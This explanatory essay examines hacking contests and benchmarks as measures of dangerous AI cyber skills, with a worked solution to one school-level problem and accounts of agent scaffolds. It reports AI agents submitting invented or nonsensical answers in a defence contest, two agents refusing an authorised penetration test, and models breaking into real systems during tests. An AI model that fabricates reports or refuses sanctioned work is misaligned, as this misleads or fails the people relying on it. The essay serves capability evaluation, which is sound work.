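# Public capability competitions as a way of tracking dangerous AI skills

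## Hacking contests and published benchmarks

Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking contest in which teams solve security problems and prove each solution by submitting a hidden string of text, called the flag. The hacker conference DEF CON has hosted one since 1996, and contests now run all year, online and in person, for everyone from schoolchildren to professionals. In recent years some organisers have let AI systems enter, and some researchers want to use the results to track how good AI has become at hacking. Whether that would work depends largely on how organisers run the contests.

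### One problem, from download to flag

picoCTF is a contest and practice site for school pupils. Its 2021 edition included a problem with the title "information". The player downloads a picture, cat.jpg, and gets one hint: "Files can always be changed in a secret way." Looking at the picture doesn't help. But an image file also carries metadata, a block of text about the file itself, and the solution posted as *information* on CTFtime, a site that lists contests and archives such write-ups, starts there. A free program, exiftool, prints the metadata. Most of it is ordinary (the picture is 2560 by 1598 pixels), but the field for the licence holds a long jumble of letters and digits that starts with "cGljb0NURn". The jumble is base64, a standard way of writing data in plain characters. It isn't a cipher, and any decoder reverses it. Out comes picoCTF{the_m3tadata_1s_modified}. The player pastes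 that into the scoring site, which checks it against the stored answer and awards the points.

No judge looks at the method, so a program can mark these problems, which is a large part of why AI researchers like them. The example also shows how much familiarity helps. Every flag that opens with "picoCTF{" has the same first ten characters in base64, so a player who has seen one encoded will recognise the next on sight.

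### Formats and scoring

*CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, examined 22 notable contests closely and gathered statistics on 879 public ones. Most used the Jeopardy format, in which teams earn points by solving separate problems from a fixed list, in more or less any order. The usual categories are cryptography, forensics, web sites, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code) and "pwn" (breaking into a running service). Some problems consist only of files, while others need a connection to a remote server, which some software entrants cannot make. Teams work on their own copies of the problems, so they cannot interfere with each other.

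In the attack-defence format, each team looks after machines running flawed services and has to repair its own while breaking into everyone else's. Teams earn points at regular intervals, perhaps every minute, for each machine they control, usually only if the service still works, so that nobody can win by shutting services down. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider this the more realistic format. Public contests seldom use it because it is harder to run, riskier to open to strangers, and can let one very strong team shut the others out early.

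Points in a Jeopardy contest are less solid than they look, because many organisers use dynamic scoring: the more teams solve a problem, the less it is worth. The documentation of CTFd, a widely used program for running contests, gives the rule in *Dynamic Value*. With a starting value $I$, a minimum $m$, and a number of solves $d$ at which the value reaches that minimum, a problem with $s$ solves is worth

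$$V(s)=\frac{m-I}{d^{2}}\,s^{2}+I$$

rounded up, and never less than $m$. Take a problem that starts at 500 points and falls to 100 after 50 solves. After 10 solves it is worth 484, after 25 it is worth 400, and after 40 only 244. The cut applies to everyone, including teams that solved the problem on the first morning. A team's total thus depends on who else turned up and what they managed, and a crowd of AI agents clearing the easy problems would lower the value of those problems for the human teams too. (CTFd lets organisers hide an entrant from the scoreboard, and a hidden entrant's solves leave the values alone.) A count of problems solved avoids this difficulty, though it treats a trivial problem and a fiendish one alike.

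CTFd breaks ties by speed. If two teams reach 100 points by solving the same problem five minutes apart, it ranks the earlier team higher. This rarely matters much among human beginners, but it can decide the whole order near the top of a contest that many teams finish, which can favor AI entrants because software is fast.

### Agents, scaffolds and the purpose of testing

A language model by itself only produces text. To play, it has to become an agent, which acts in steps by running commands and reading the results. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes about the simplest version. A program gives the model the task and a record of earlier commands and their output, and prompts it for the next command. The program runs that command on an isolated computer, adds the output to the record, and repeats the process until the model submits the right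 flag or runs out of turns. On the cat picture, such an agent would run exiftool, read the odd licence field, run a decoder on it and submit the result.

The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, the loop, the installed hacking tools, the limit on turns, and the rule for cutting off long output. Some parts that look minor still affect the score. The best agent that Turtayev and colleagues built solved 81 of 85 school-level problems. When they removed only the feature that made the model give its commands in a fixed format, it solved 73. A contest or benchmark score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together, although headline writers tend to credit the model.

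Researchers call an AI skill a dangerous capability if it could cause serious harm when misused or used without control. Hacking is a standard example, and hacking evaluations are meant to measure how much a model could help someone with bad intentions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) lists policymakers, companies that provide models, and other researchers as wanting such measurements. The companies have the most immediate use for them, since they decide whether to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards. Several have published frameworks that tie those decisions to test results. Government institutes run their own tests and advise ministers. A result can also trigger more testing. According to *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026), an article for the software vendor Jamf, Meta first tests models on a set of old contest problems, and those that do well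 go on to more realistic trials.

If a score used in a release decision overstates a model's hacking skill, it may keep a useful tool from network defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. If the score is too low, a capable assistant for attackers may go on general release, which is hard to reverse. Evaluators therefore care more about the most that anyone could get out of a model than about its average performance, and they need to measure that maximum before the next model arrives.

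### Benchmarks made from old contests

Researchers usually measure dangerous AI skills with static benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which they score one model after another. In cybersecurity, many of these benchmarks consist of problems from past hacking contests.

In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) built InterCode-CTF from 100 picoCTF problems, packaging each as an instruction, its accompanying files and the hidden flag, to run inside a sealed virtual machine. NYU CTF Bench, released by a group at New York University in 2024, contains 200 problems from CSAW, a student-run security event at the same university, according to Shapira. Cybench has only 40 problems, but they come from contests aimed at professionals: 17 from Hack The Box, a company that sells security training and hosts contests, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from a contest run by Hong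 Kong's computer emergency team. All 40 problems date from between October 2022 and March 2024.

Zhang and colleagues describe some of the Cybench problems as toys that resemble puzzles and others as accurate simulations of professional hacking. In one problem, the solver must break into a website whose files reveal a password and whose check of the one-time code accepts the value "true" in place of the number. They measure difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each problem in the original contest, which ranges from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

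Much of the interest in live contests arose because these benchmarks became saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to separate them. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 InterCode-CTF problems in 2023, and a year later Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% of the usable ones, allowing several attempts at each. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a page in a public collection of AI tests, gives 93.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 89.7% for GPT-5.1, both models from late 2025, on a single pass through 78 problems. The standard errors are about three points each, so the test can no longer separate the two models. Scores on Cybench rose in a similar way. In 2024 the best of eight models solved 17.5% of it without help, and none solved a problem that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. By 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% at the first attempt, as Shapira reports from Meta's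 own evaluation.

It is hard to tell from the scores alone how much of that rise is skill, because the problems had been public for years. Zhang and colleagues thank the contest organisers for releasing the problems with detailed write-ups, a practice that this community considers good manners and that Janse van Rensburg and Baker recommend. It gave the benchmarks their material, but it also put the answers on the internet.

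Hacking contests and published benchmarks largely use the same kind of problem, contests before it is published and benchmarks after. This limits what a live contest can add. If hunting for flags is a poor test of the ability to break into a real company, using new problems does not make it a better one.

### From 2016 to 2026

Automated systems entered hacking contests long before language models could. On 4 August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, an attack-defence contest only for machines. More than 100 teams had started and seven reached the final. According to DARPA's *CGC* page, each system had to find flaws in software written for the contest, on a network with no outside connection. Systems earned points for protecting their hosts, finding weaknesses in others and keeping their programs working. They used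 techniques such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million.

The organisers of DEF CON's contest, Legitimate Business Syndicate, then invited Mayhem to play human teams that same week. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, said that any finish but last would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last of 15, but only narrowly. It had 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016), and it was ahead of human teams at several points in the game.

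Language models entered hacking contests through education. CSAW has run a contest for them since 2023, but people are allowed to steer the model, and flags are only part of the score. In 2025, problems solved counted for 30% of the score and creativity for 50%, according to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026). This format suits teaching, but it is of little use for measuring what AI can do by itself.

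In March 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up the first open AI tracks at two Hack The Box contests, AI vs. Humans and the much larger Cyber Apocalypse. In these parts of the contests, any developer's agent could attempt the same problems as the human teams, or similar ones. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, call AI vs. Humans the first event to put fully autonomous agents publicly against experienced human teams in real time. Mayhem arguably did so earlier, though it played by invitation and without a language model. By then DARPA had moved on to the AI Cyber Challenge, in which systems find and repair flaws in real open-source software.

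By 2026, teams were entering AI agents in ordinary hacking contests. At BSidesSF 2026, a contest attached to a San Francisco security conference, the company Veria Labs entered an agent that runs several models on each problem at once and shares useful findings among them. The company reported that the agent solved all 52 problems, and the standings put it first of 688 teams. Shapira notes that fifteen other teams also had the maximum score, so only the ordering of ties put Veria Labs ahead of them. The organisers of DEF CON's 2026 qualifying round barred fully autonomous teams and asked the rest to declare how much AI they used.

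### The proposal

Petrov and Volkov argue that all this activity could be used to track AI hacking skill. Organisers already hold hundreds of contests a year, each with new problems and many with a large field of human teams for comparison. They say the contests still need modest funding for prizes and coordination so that they can add AI tracks. Government agencies would then get a cheap, current measure of that skill in terms a minister can follow ("better than 90% of the human teams" instead of a percentage on a test few have heard of). AI companies would get a check on their own evaluations, and the organisers would get some publicity. In time the tracks might need little or no public money.

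Palisade has a stake in this, since it organised the tracks and entered agents of its own. The $7,500 in the paper is prize money. It leaves out the problems, which Hack The Box supplied, and the entrants' own labour, which for one team came to about 500 hours of development. A government that relied on such tracks every year would need other people to remain willing to contribute this work. It would also give up the one clear advantage of a frozen benchmark, which is that next year's model faces the same problems as this year's.

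How the proposal compares with benchmarks depends mainly on contamination, elicitation, incentives and information hazards. Contamination occurs when the problems or their solutions are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. It should be less of a problem in contests, whose problems are new on the day, at least in their details (organisers reuse ideas). Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and Petrov and Volkov expect rival teams to find what a single laboratory overlooks. Incentives could distort the results of either method, since a company that tests its own model has reasons to prefer some results, while contest entrants choose themselves and the ablest may not want to reveal what they have. Information hazards are the risks that arise from spreading true information. A benchmark score can be published on its own, but a contest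 tends to leave behind solutions, methods and sometimes tools, such as the open-source agent that Veria Labs entered at BSidesSF.

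## What a rank against human teams shows

Contest results come in three forms. A rank is an entrant's place on the final scoreboard. The share of problems solved is a plain fraction, such as 19 of 20. A percentile relates the rank to the size of the field. An entrant that comes $r$th among $N$ teams is in the top $r/N$ of the field and has finished ahead of a share

$$\frac{N-r}{N}$$

of it. "Better than 90% of the human teams" is a percentile, and anyone who computes one has to decide which teams belong in $N$. In an open contest that choice matters a good deal, because many of the teams that sign up never solve a problem.

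### AI vs. Humans

AI vs. Humans ran for 48 hours from 14 to 16 March 2025 and had 20 problems, all in cryptography and reverse engineering. Petrov and Volkov chose these categories so that agents could work without connecting to a remote service. They aimed for a difficulty at which React&Plan, an older Palisade agent, would solve about half the problems, judging by its results on similar past tasks. It solved 14 of the 20 but still came last among the seven agents on the scoreboard. Four agents solved 19 problems and a fifth solved 18.

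The best agent, CAI from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, finished 20th. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), the organiser's own account, 19 human teams solved all 20 problems, so 20th was the highest possible place for a team that missed one. The four agents with 19 solves came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, and the agent with 18 came 34th. Every team from 20th to 33rd therefore had 19 solves, and only speed determined their order.

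One of those agents shows how little such a gap can mean. Anthropic's Claude came 30th. *Claude Does Cyber Competitions* (2025) reports that the researcher in charge, who was moving into a new apartment, started the agent 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that with a punctual start the same model would have come 22nd, ahead of every other AI team. First place among the AI teams doesn't fit Petrov and Volkov's scoreboard, which has two other agents in 20th and 21st place.

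No agent solved the last problem, and only about 14% of active human teams did, the lowest share for any problem. Hack The Box guessed that it may have required inspecting a program's memory while it ran or untangling heavily scrambled code, but did not confirm either explanation.

The agents were fast, but so were the best human teams, and a team of two people finished second. Claude and the fastest human team were level for roughly the first 17 minutes, even though Anthropic was running several copies of Claude on different problems at once. The quickest human teams told Petrov and Volkov that their speed came from long experience of similar contests and familiarity with the standard techniques.

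Of the 403 registered teams, 245 solved no problems. CAI's 20th place put it in the top 5% of all registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one problem. Petrov and Volkov report both figures, but the abstract of their paper gives only the first.

The sources differ slightly on how many teams solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov count 158, Anthropic 161 and Alias Robotics 163, and Alias Robotics ranks its own agent 21st. Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves, while Petrov and Volkov list seven agents, four of them with 19. These differences hardly affect the percentile, since 20th of 158 is the top 12.7% and 21st of 163 is the top 12.9%. Including the 245 teams without a solve would change it far more.

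### Cyber Apocalypse

A week later some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's annual contest, which ran from 21 to 26 March. It drew 18,369 players in 8,129 teams, of which 3,994 solved at least one of the 62 problems. Only two AI teams took part, with four agents between them, three of which were Palisade's. The fourth, CAI, again did best of the agents, solving 20 problems and finishing 859th.

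The table works out the percentiles for both contests, using Petrov and Volkov's ranks and field sizes.

| Contest and agent | Problems solved | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams with a solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 | top 5% | top 13% |
| AI vs. Humans, Palisade's Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 21 | top 5% | top 13% |
| AI vs. Humans, Palisade's React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 66 | top 16% | top 42% |
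| Cyber Apocalypse, CAI | 20 of 62 | 859 | top 11% | top 22% |
| Cyber Apocalypse, Palisade's Claude Code | 5 of 62 | 2,496 | top 31% | top 62% |
| Cyber Apocalypse, Palisade's React&Plan | 2 of 62 | 3,199 | top 39% | top 80% |

Between the two contests, the share of problems CAI solved fell from 95% to 32%, but CAI slipped only from the top 5% of registered teams to the top 11%. Harder problems hold every team back, so a rank partly corrects for difficulty, which is the best argument for using it instead of a raw count of solves.

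The bottom row shows a weakness of the same measure, since an agent can outperform most human teams while solving very few problems. React&Plan solved two of the 62 problems and still finished ahead of 61% of the registered teams. A single solve was enough to finish ahead of 51% of the field, because 4,135 teams solved none.

Palisade's agents also did poorly because about two thirds of the problems required a connection to an external machine, which their scaffolds weren't built to make. That left around 20 problems they could realistically attempt. Palisade's Claude Code agent fell from 21st place to 2,496th within a week, and much of the drop came from the software around the model. Someone who saw only the second result would have badly underrated the agent.

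Petrov and Volkov round CAI's result to the top 10% and write that the best AI "outperforms 90% humans". CAI outperformed 89.4% of registered teams, so the rounding is reasonable. (They also used the Cyber Apocalypse data to estimate a time horizon of about one hour, meaning that an AI completes half of the tasks that take a human that long.) A further problem with CAI's 859th place is that its owners switched it off after three hours.

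### Ranks during a contest and at the end

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe CAI's results in five 2025 contests. They work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and present its record as a run of victories. But they report both the best rank the agent reached along the way and its final rank.

| Contest | Teams | Best rank on the way | Final rank | Result | Time active |
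|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 | 6th, within 3 hours | 21st | 19 of 20 flags | 3 hours |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd, at 3 hours | 859th | 30 of 77 flags | 3 hours |
| Dragos OT CTF | over 1,200 | 1st, at 7–8 hours | 6th | 32 of 34 flags | 24 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th | 21st | 58 solves | 24 hours |
| Neurogrid | 155, all AI | 1st, at 6 hours | 1st | 41 of 45 flags | 48 hours |

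The company counts 30 of 77 flags at Cyber Apocalypse (39%), while Petrov and Volkov count 20 of 62 problems (32%) for the same work. The counts differ because some problems had more than one flag.

CAI ranked 22nd in Cyber Apocalypse after three hours and 859th at the end, and neither rank is a fair estimate of its skill. The contest lasts for days, so many human teams have barely begun in the first hours, and an agent that solves the easy problems quickly will rank high. By the end, CAI was no longer playing, and more than 800 teams had passed it. A fair rank would probably be somewhere between the two, but there isn't enough data to determine where.

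Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tend to favour the early figures. Their mean percentile of 99.04 across the five contests is based on CAI's best ranks, not its final ones. They put the lowest of the five percentiles at 97.8, but sixth place in AI vs. Humans, among the 163 teams in their own table, is only the 96th percentile. Sixth among the 403 registered teams would be 98.5, so they seem to have used the larger number for the average and the smaller one in the table. They also list first place at Dragos among CAI's achievements, although it led that contest only for a while and finished sixth.

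The Dragos contest, on the security of industrial control systems, lasted 48 hours, and CAI's developer paused the agent halfway through. The pause may not have affected its score much, because CAI last gained points after about 20 hours, when by the developer's account it had run out of problems it was confident of solving. CAI finished sixth with 18,900 points, and the top human teams had 19,900. The gap was the value of one hard problem, "Moot Force", which CAI had failed to solve.

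By contrast, CAI joined Pointer Overflow on day 51 of 64, when the leaders were close to the maximum of 16,000 points. It scored 11,500. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues project that it would have reached the maximum in about 80 hours. This assumes that it would have kept up its pace on the problems it had not yet attempted, which were probably the hardest.

A result from Anthropic is evidence against such projections. In June 2025, the company entered Claude in an invitation-only contest at Airbnb for teams from large technology companies, with about 180 teams of up to five people. Claude solved 13 of the 30 problems within an hour, which put it in fourth place, or the top 2%. It kept running for the rest of the contest but solved only two more problems over the next two days and finished 39th, in the top 22%. Its rank fell because it had run out of problems it could solve while the human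 teams kept solving more.

### The same model in easy and hard contests

The Airbnb contest was one of seven that Anthropic entered in 2025. Claude's best percentile came from picoCTF, the contest for school pupils, where it solved 32 of 41 problems and came 297th of 10,460 teams. That is the top 3%, or the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one problem. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that the entry began when a researcher at a hotel noticed that the contest had started and pasted the first problem into the ordinary chat website.

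Weeks later, in April, Anthropic entered Claude in two contests for experts. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, despite many attempts, or in the qualifying round for DEF CON's contest. The model was probably much the same throughout the spring, since Axios names Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the company's most advanced at the time. Claude went from the top 3% in one contest to zero in two others because the problems and the competitors were different.

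Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams that entered, so it tied with most of the field and its percentile can look respectable. The number of solves is much clearer here than any rank.

Claude didn't win any of the seven competitions. Anthropic's summary, that Claude often placed in the top quarter but trailed the best human teams on the hardest problems, is more accurate than Axios's statement that it had been "quietly racking up wins in student hacking competitions".

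The two remaining entries were in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams keep a network like a company's running while professional hackers attack it. Claude came 10th of 28 in a qualifying round for the western United States and sixth of nine in the regional final. Neither rank is a direct comparison with the students, because Claude competed under different conditions. In the qualifier, the attackers went easier on Claude than on the students. In the final, Claude did not have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, because Anthropic couldn't reproduce the students' set-up. Claude also had problems that no student would have. For example, one server played an animation of an aquarium to anyone who logged on, and the pictures of fish filled the model's working memory until it lost track of its task.

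### Anthropic's entries in 2026

Anthropic returned to the CCDC in 2026. The list of articles on Anthropic's red-team blog runs to June 2026 and includes nothing about these entries, so the accounts come from other people. One is a member of the red team who writes under the name qweary. In *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, qweary (2026) reports that a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents came fifth of nine in the western regional final in March. (The author is promoting an attack tool built on Claude, and Anthropic paid for some of the red team's use of the model.)

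The AI team's rank, fifth out of nine, combines two very different performances and doesn't show how the team behaved. The team did worse than most of the students at keeping its services running. For the business tasks that organisers hand out during the contest, qweary believes it submitted more answers than all the other teams combined, though the judges found over half of them nonsensical, invented or incomplete. When the red team sent it a message hinting that some of its services were compromised, it began shutting them down.

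The AI team's move from sixth of nine in 2025 to fifth of nine in 2026 is a poor measure of its progress. The organisers excused it from some of the hardware in both years, and in 2026 Anthropic gave each student team $100 of credit to use Claude, so the AI was competing with students who could use the same AI. When a model improves, its rank may not change if its rivals use it too.

At the national final in April, Anthropic's team came seventh of 11, behind six student teams and ahead of four. The student teams had all come through regional contests. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, concludes that AI systems cannot yet match the country's most promising computer science students, but that is true only of the six teams that finished above Anthropic's. Each student team had eight members, according to the story,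 while Anthropic's had up to 32 agents.

The attackers also varied between teams. qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, explains that the organisers assigned two to four attackers to each defending team. The pair attacking Anthropic's agents relied heavily on Claude Code and sometimes left it running the attack while they went to lunch. Other teams faced people with different habits, so a team's place depended partly on who was attacking it, whereas everyone in a Jeopardy contest gets the same problems.

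### Codegate 2026

Most of the results so far come from student events or contests that anyone could enter. Codegate, a South Korean contest that began in 2008, offers a stricter comparison. The organisers invited an "AI hacker", developed by the university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum, to the 2026 final in Seoul on 23 and 24 July. It worked without human help on the same problems as the human contestants and came 18th in the general division.

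The AI's eighteenth place in the final put it ahead of only three teams. The rules posted on CTFtime allowed 20 human teams of up to four members each, 19 from the qualifying round and the previous year's winner. The ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, counted 21 entrants including the AI.

The AI's rank also changed during the contest, as CAI's had. At 11 in the morning, an hour after the start, it was 18th with 750 points. By two in the afternoon it was seventh, and an official said it had briefly been higher. The organisers warned against giving these ranks much weight, because the contest used dynamic scoring and many teams were holding back answers they had found. By the next morning the AI was 18th again.

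The same system also came second in the junior division, a 12-hour contest for individuals under 19. *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026) reports both results. Each division had 20 human finalists, and the AI finished ahead of 95% of the juniors and 15% of the general teams. The two divisions had partly different problems, and the juniors competed alone rather than in teams of four. Still, a press office could have chosen either percentage to describe the same AI's performance at the same event.

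The Korean article *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) treated 18th place as a disappointing result that showed AI still falling short of human strategy and judgement. But the finalists were a very select group. The online qualifier had drawn 3,333 people from 88 countries across the two divisions, and almost all of them were eliminated. The AI entered by invitation, without having to qualify, so nobody knows where it would have placed in that larger field. If it had competed only in the qualifier and beaten most of the entrants, the headlines would probably have been about AI outperforming thousands of hackers.

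### What "better than 90%" means

CAI finished 859th in Cyber Apocalypse, ahead of 7,270 registered teams, but 4,135 of those had solved nothing. The scoreboard doesn't show whether these teams tried hard and failed or never opened a problem. CAI beat 78% of the teams that solved at least one problem. This is the better figure to quote, though the cut-off is crude because one easy solve is enough to count as active.

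Most of the teams that remain aren't professionals either. Petrov and Volkov say that entrants to both of their contests ranged from casual players to professionals. Many people enter to learn, or for an evening's fun. An agent doesn't get tired or bored, and it can work on several problems at once. So a team may finish behind an agent because its members lacked the skill, or because they had less time to spend on the contest.

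The Cyber Apocalypse result shows only that, in three hours, one agent solved more challenges than about 90% of the teams that signed up for one large public contest, and half of those teams solved nothing. Many readers will take "better than 90% of humans" to mean "better than 90% of hackers", which goes well beyond this evidence. Read literally, the phrase would be too modest, since most people could not solve a reverse-engineering problem at all.

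When judging dangerous capabilities, it is more useful to know how many teams still beat an agent, and what they can do that it can't, than how many amateurs it has passed. In AI vs. Humans, 19 human teams finished above every agent by solving a problem that no agent solved. At Codegate, 17 teams did better than the AI over 24 hours. In Hack The Box data from 2026, the best human team still solved more problems than the best AI-assisted one (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

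Those leading teams are also an unreliable benchmark because they now use AI too. Yu, reporting on Codegate, attributes victory there largely to how well teams combined several AI models. A gap between the top human teams and an autonomous agent may therefore reflect what skilled people add to AI rather than what they can do without it.

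## Whether capturing flags shows the ability to do harm

Even if a contest ranked every agent and human team with perfect accuracy, a government worried about cyberattacks would still need reason to think that the ranking reflects the ability to carry them out. Test designers call this validity, meaning the grounds for treating a score as evidence of a skill. A written driving test, for example, can be fair and hard to cheat on but still be poor evidence that someone can park.

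The inference from contest results to danger runs roughly like this:

1. The agent solved the contest's problems.
2. Solving them takes skills that real attacks need.
3. Whatever else real attacks need is also within reach, either of the agent or of the person using it.
4. So the agent adds to the danger.

Even people who build these tests don't treat the inference as proven. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combined contest problems, attack-defence games and knowledge quizzes into one large benchmark. They write in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that they cannot yet guarantee that benchmark scores translate into professional security work.

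### What a flag proves

Contests support the first premise best, because an agent cannot get a flag with an answer that merely sounds right. Still, the agent may have seen the solution before, or a person may have helped it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the policy institute RAND, describes a less obvious problem. One AI model saved time and money by using the progress that a different model had already made on a target. A correct flag in such a case doesn't mean the model that captured it could have done the whole job.

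There is decent evidence that capturing flags and doing harm draw on overlapping skills. Contest authors often model their problems on real flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by a company that worked with OpenAI on the testing, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Finding flaws in programs is also much of what contests reward.

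But many real attacks need little of this skill. Attackers reuse stolen passwords, trick employees or find carelessly configured systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 some models got into real systems while undergoing security tests, and that most of them did so by basic means. The models came from four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent that fails every hard cryptography problem might still do damage this way, so contest scores can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

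### Contests and professional testing

The closest legal equivalent of a real attack is a penetration test, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems and explain how they did it. Include Security sells these tests, and its *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), written after its staff attended BSidesSF 2026, lists five ways they differ from a contest.

A contest problem has a single target and usually an intended route to it, while a security tester searches a vast system for the many places where it might be broken. Findings are also harder to verify. A flag immediately confirms that a contest player has succeeded, but a tester who finds exposed data has to work out whether the client meant it to be public. A contest problem may consist of one program or 200 lines of encryption code, whereas a client's software can run to millions of lines, some of which the tester can't see or run.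 Testers also spend much of their time on reporting, since the client is paying for an account of what is wrong and how much it matters. Finally, testers have to stay in scope because straying into the wrong system can cause a disaster, while a contest player who breaks the rules probably risks disqualification at worst.

Include Security concludes that AI still needs experienced people to guide it, but the firm employs such people and so has an interest in that conclusion. Its comparison is also with lawful testing. A criminal doesn't write a report for the victim, has no agreed scope to respect, and needs only one way in instead of a complete list. Three of the five differences therefore matter much less for judging danger than for judging whether AI will replace testers. The other two, verifying findings and coping with large systems, apply to criminals as well. Criminals also risk being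 noticed and thrown out, which isn't among the five differences.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Everyone started with an ordinary student account. Several existing AI agents did the same job, as did two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built for long tasks. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands out work to helper agents, and a separate component checks their findings before submission.

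With no flags to count, the researchers needed another way to keep score. A participant with $n$ findings received

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(TC_i+W_i\right)$$

where $W_i$ is a weight for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, and $TC_i$ measures technical complexity. The complexity mark adds the difficulty of detecting the weakness to the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant only confirmed the weakness without exploiting it, a fifth of the exploitation mark came off instead.

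The stronger version of ARTEMIS, which used models from several companies, came second with a score of 95.2, behind a human who scored 111.4. Nine of its 11 submissions were valid. Its rank depends partly on the scoring formula, which deliberately favours complex findings over easy ones, although an attacker has no reason to prefer a harder way in. On a plain count of valid findings, ARTEMIS would have come third, behind two people with 13 each.

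Lin and colleagues also tested the GPT-5-only version of ARTEMIS on Cybench, the benchmark of 40 old contest problems. This allows a comparison of how three of the agents performed on contest problems and on live work. CyAgent is a simpler, single-agent scaffold.

| Agent and model | Cybench problems solved | Score on the live network | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
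| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |

With GPT-5 as the model for both, ARTEMIS and CyAgent differed by about one problem on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much on the live network. It beat half of the professionals, while CyAgent scored lowest of everyone who found anything. Lin and colleagues think this is because ARTEMIS, though it adds no security knowledge, keeps the model organised over a long job, which matters less in short contest problems. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours, although it was allowed ten.

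They then looked at four weaknesses that humans had found and ARTEMIS had missed. When they gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about where to look, it found each of the four at least once. It mostly had trouble noticing that something was worth attacking. Every contest problem comes with a hint of this kind, because players know that any problem on the list contains a flaw to find.

The study lists several limits. Ten hours is short for a job that normally takes one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. The study had too few participants for proper statistical tests, and all the models date from 2025. Two of the existing agents refused the task and a third stalled early, so all three found nothing. The zeros for the two that refused reflect the models' safeguards, not their skill.

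### RAND's novices and agents

The third premise allows for a person supplying what the agent lacks. In an earlier study, RAND's researchers tested something close to this with novices and more technical users, some of whom had a background in security. Participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder problems.

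In 2026 Sperisen and colleagues gave the same problems to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human's main job was to step in when a process hung. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do what technically advanced people with chatbots could not do a year earlier.

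That conclusion goes a small step beyond the experiment, because the researchers ran the agents themselves and did not hand them to a new group of novices. The step seems safe enough, given how little the operator had to do. A bigger reservation is that the study used capture-the-flag problems, so it shows that many more people can now get flags but can't show that getting flags leads to harm. The researchers acknowledge this. They think such contests may be near saturation as tests, and they want future evaluations to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

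### Defenders who fight back

Attack-defence contests already include defenders. In *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches on a Hack The Box platform, each lasting 15 minutes. Each match had two AI teams with identical machines to defend. Each team had one agent attacking and another defending, and all the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.

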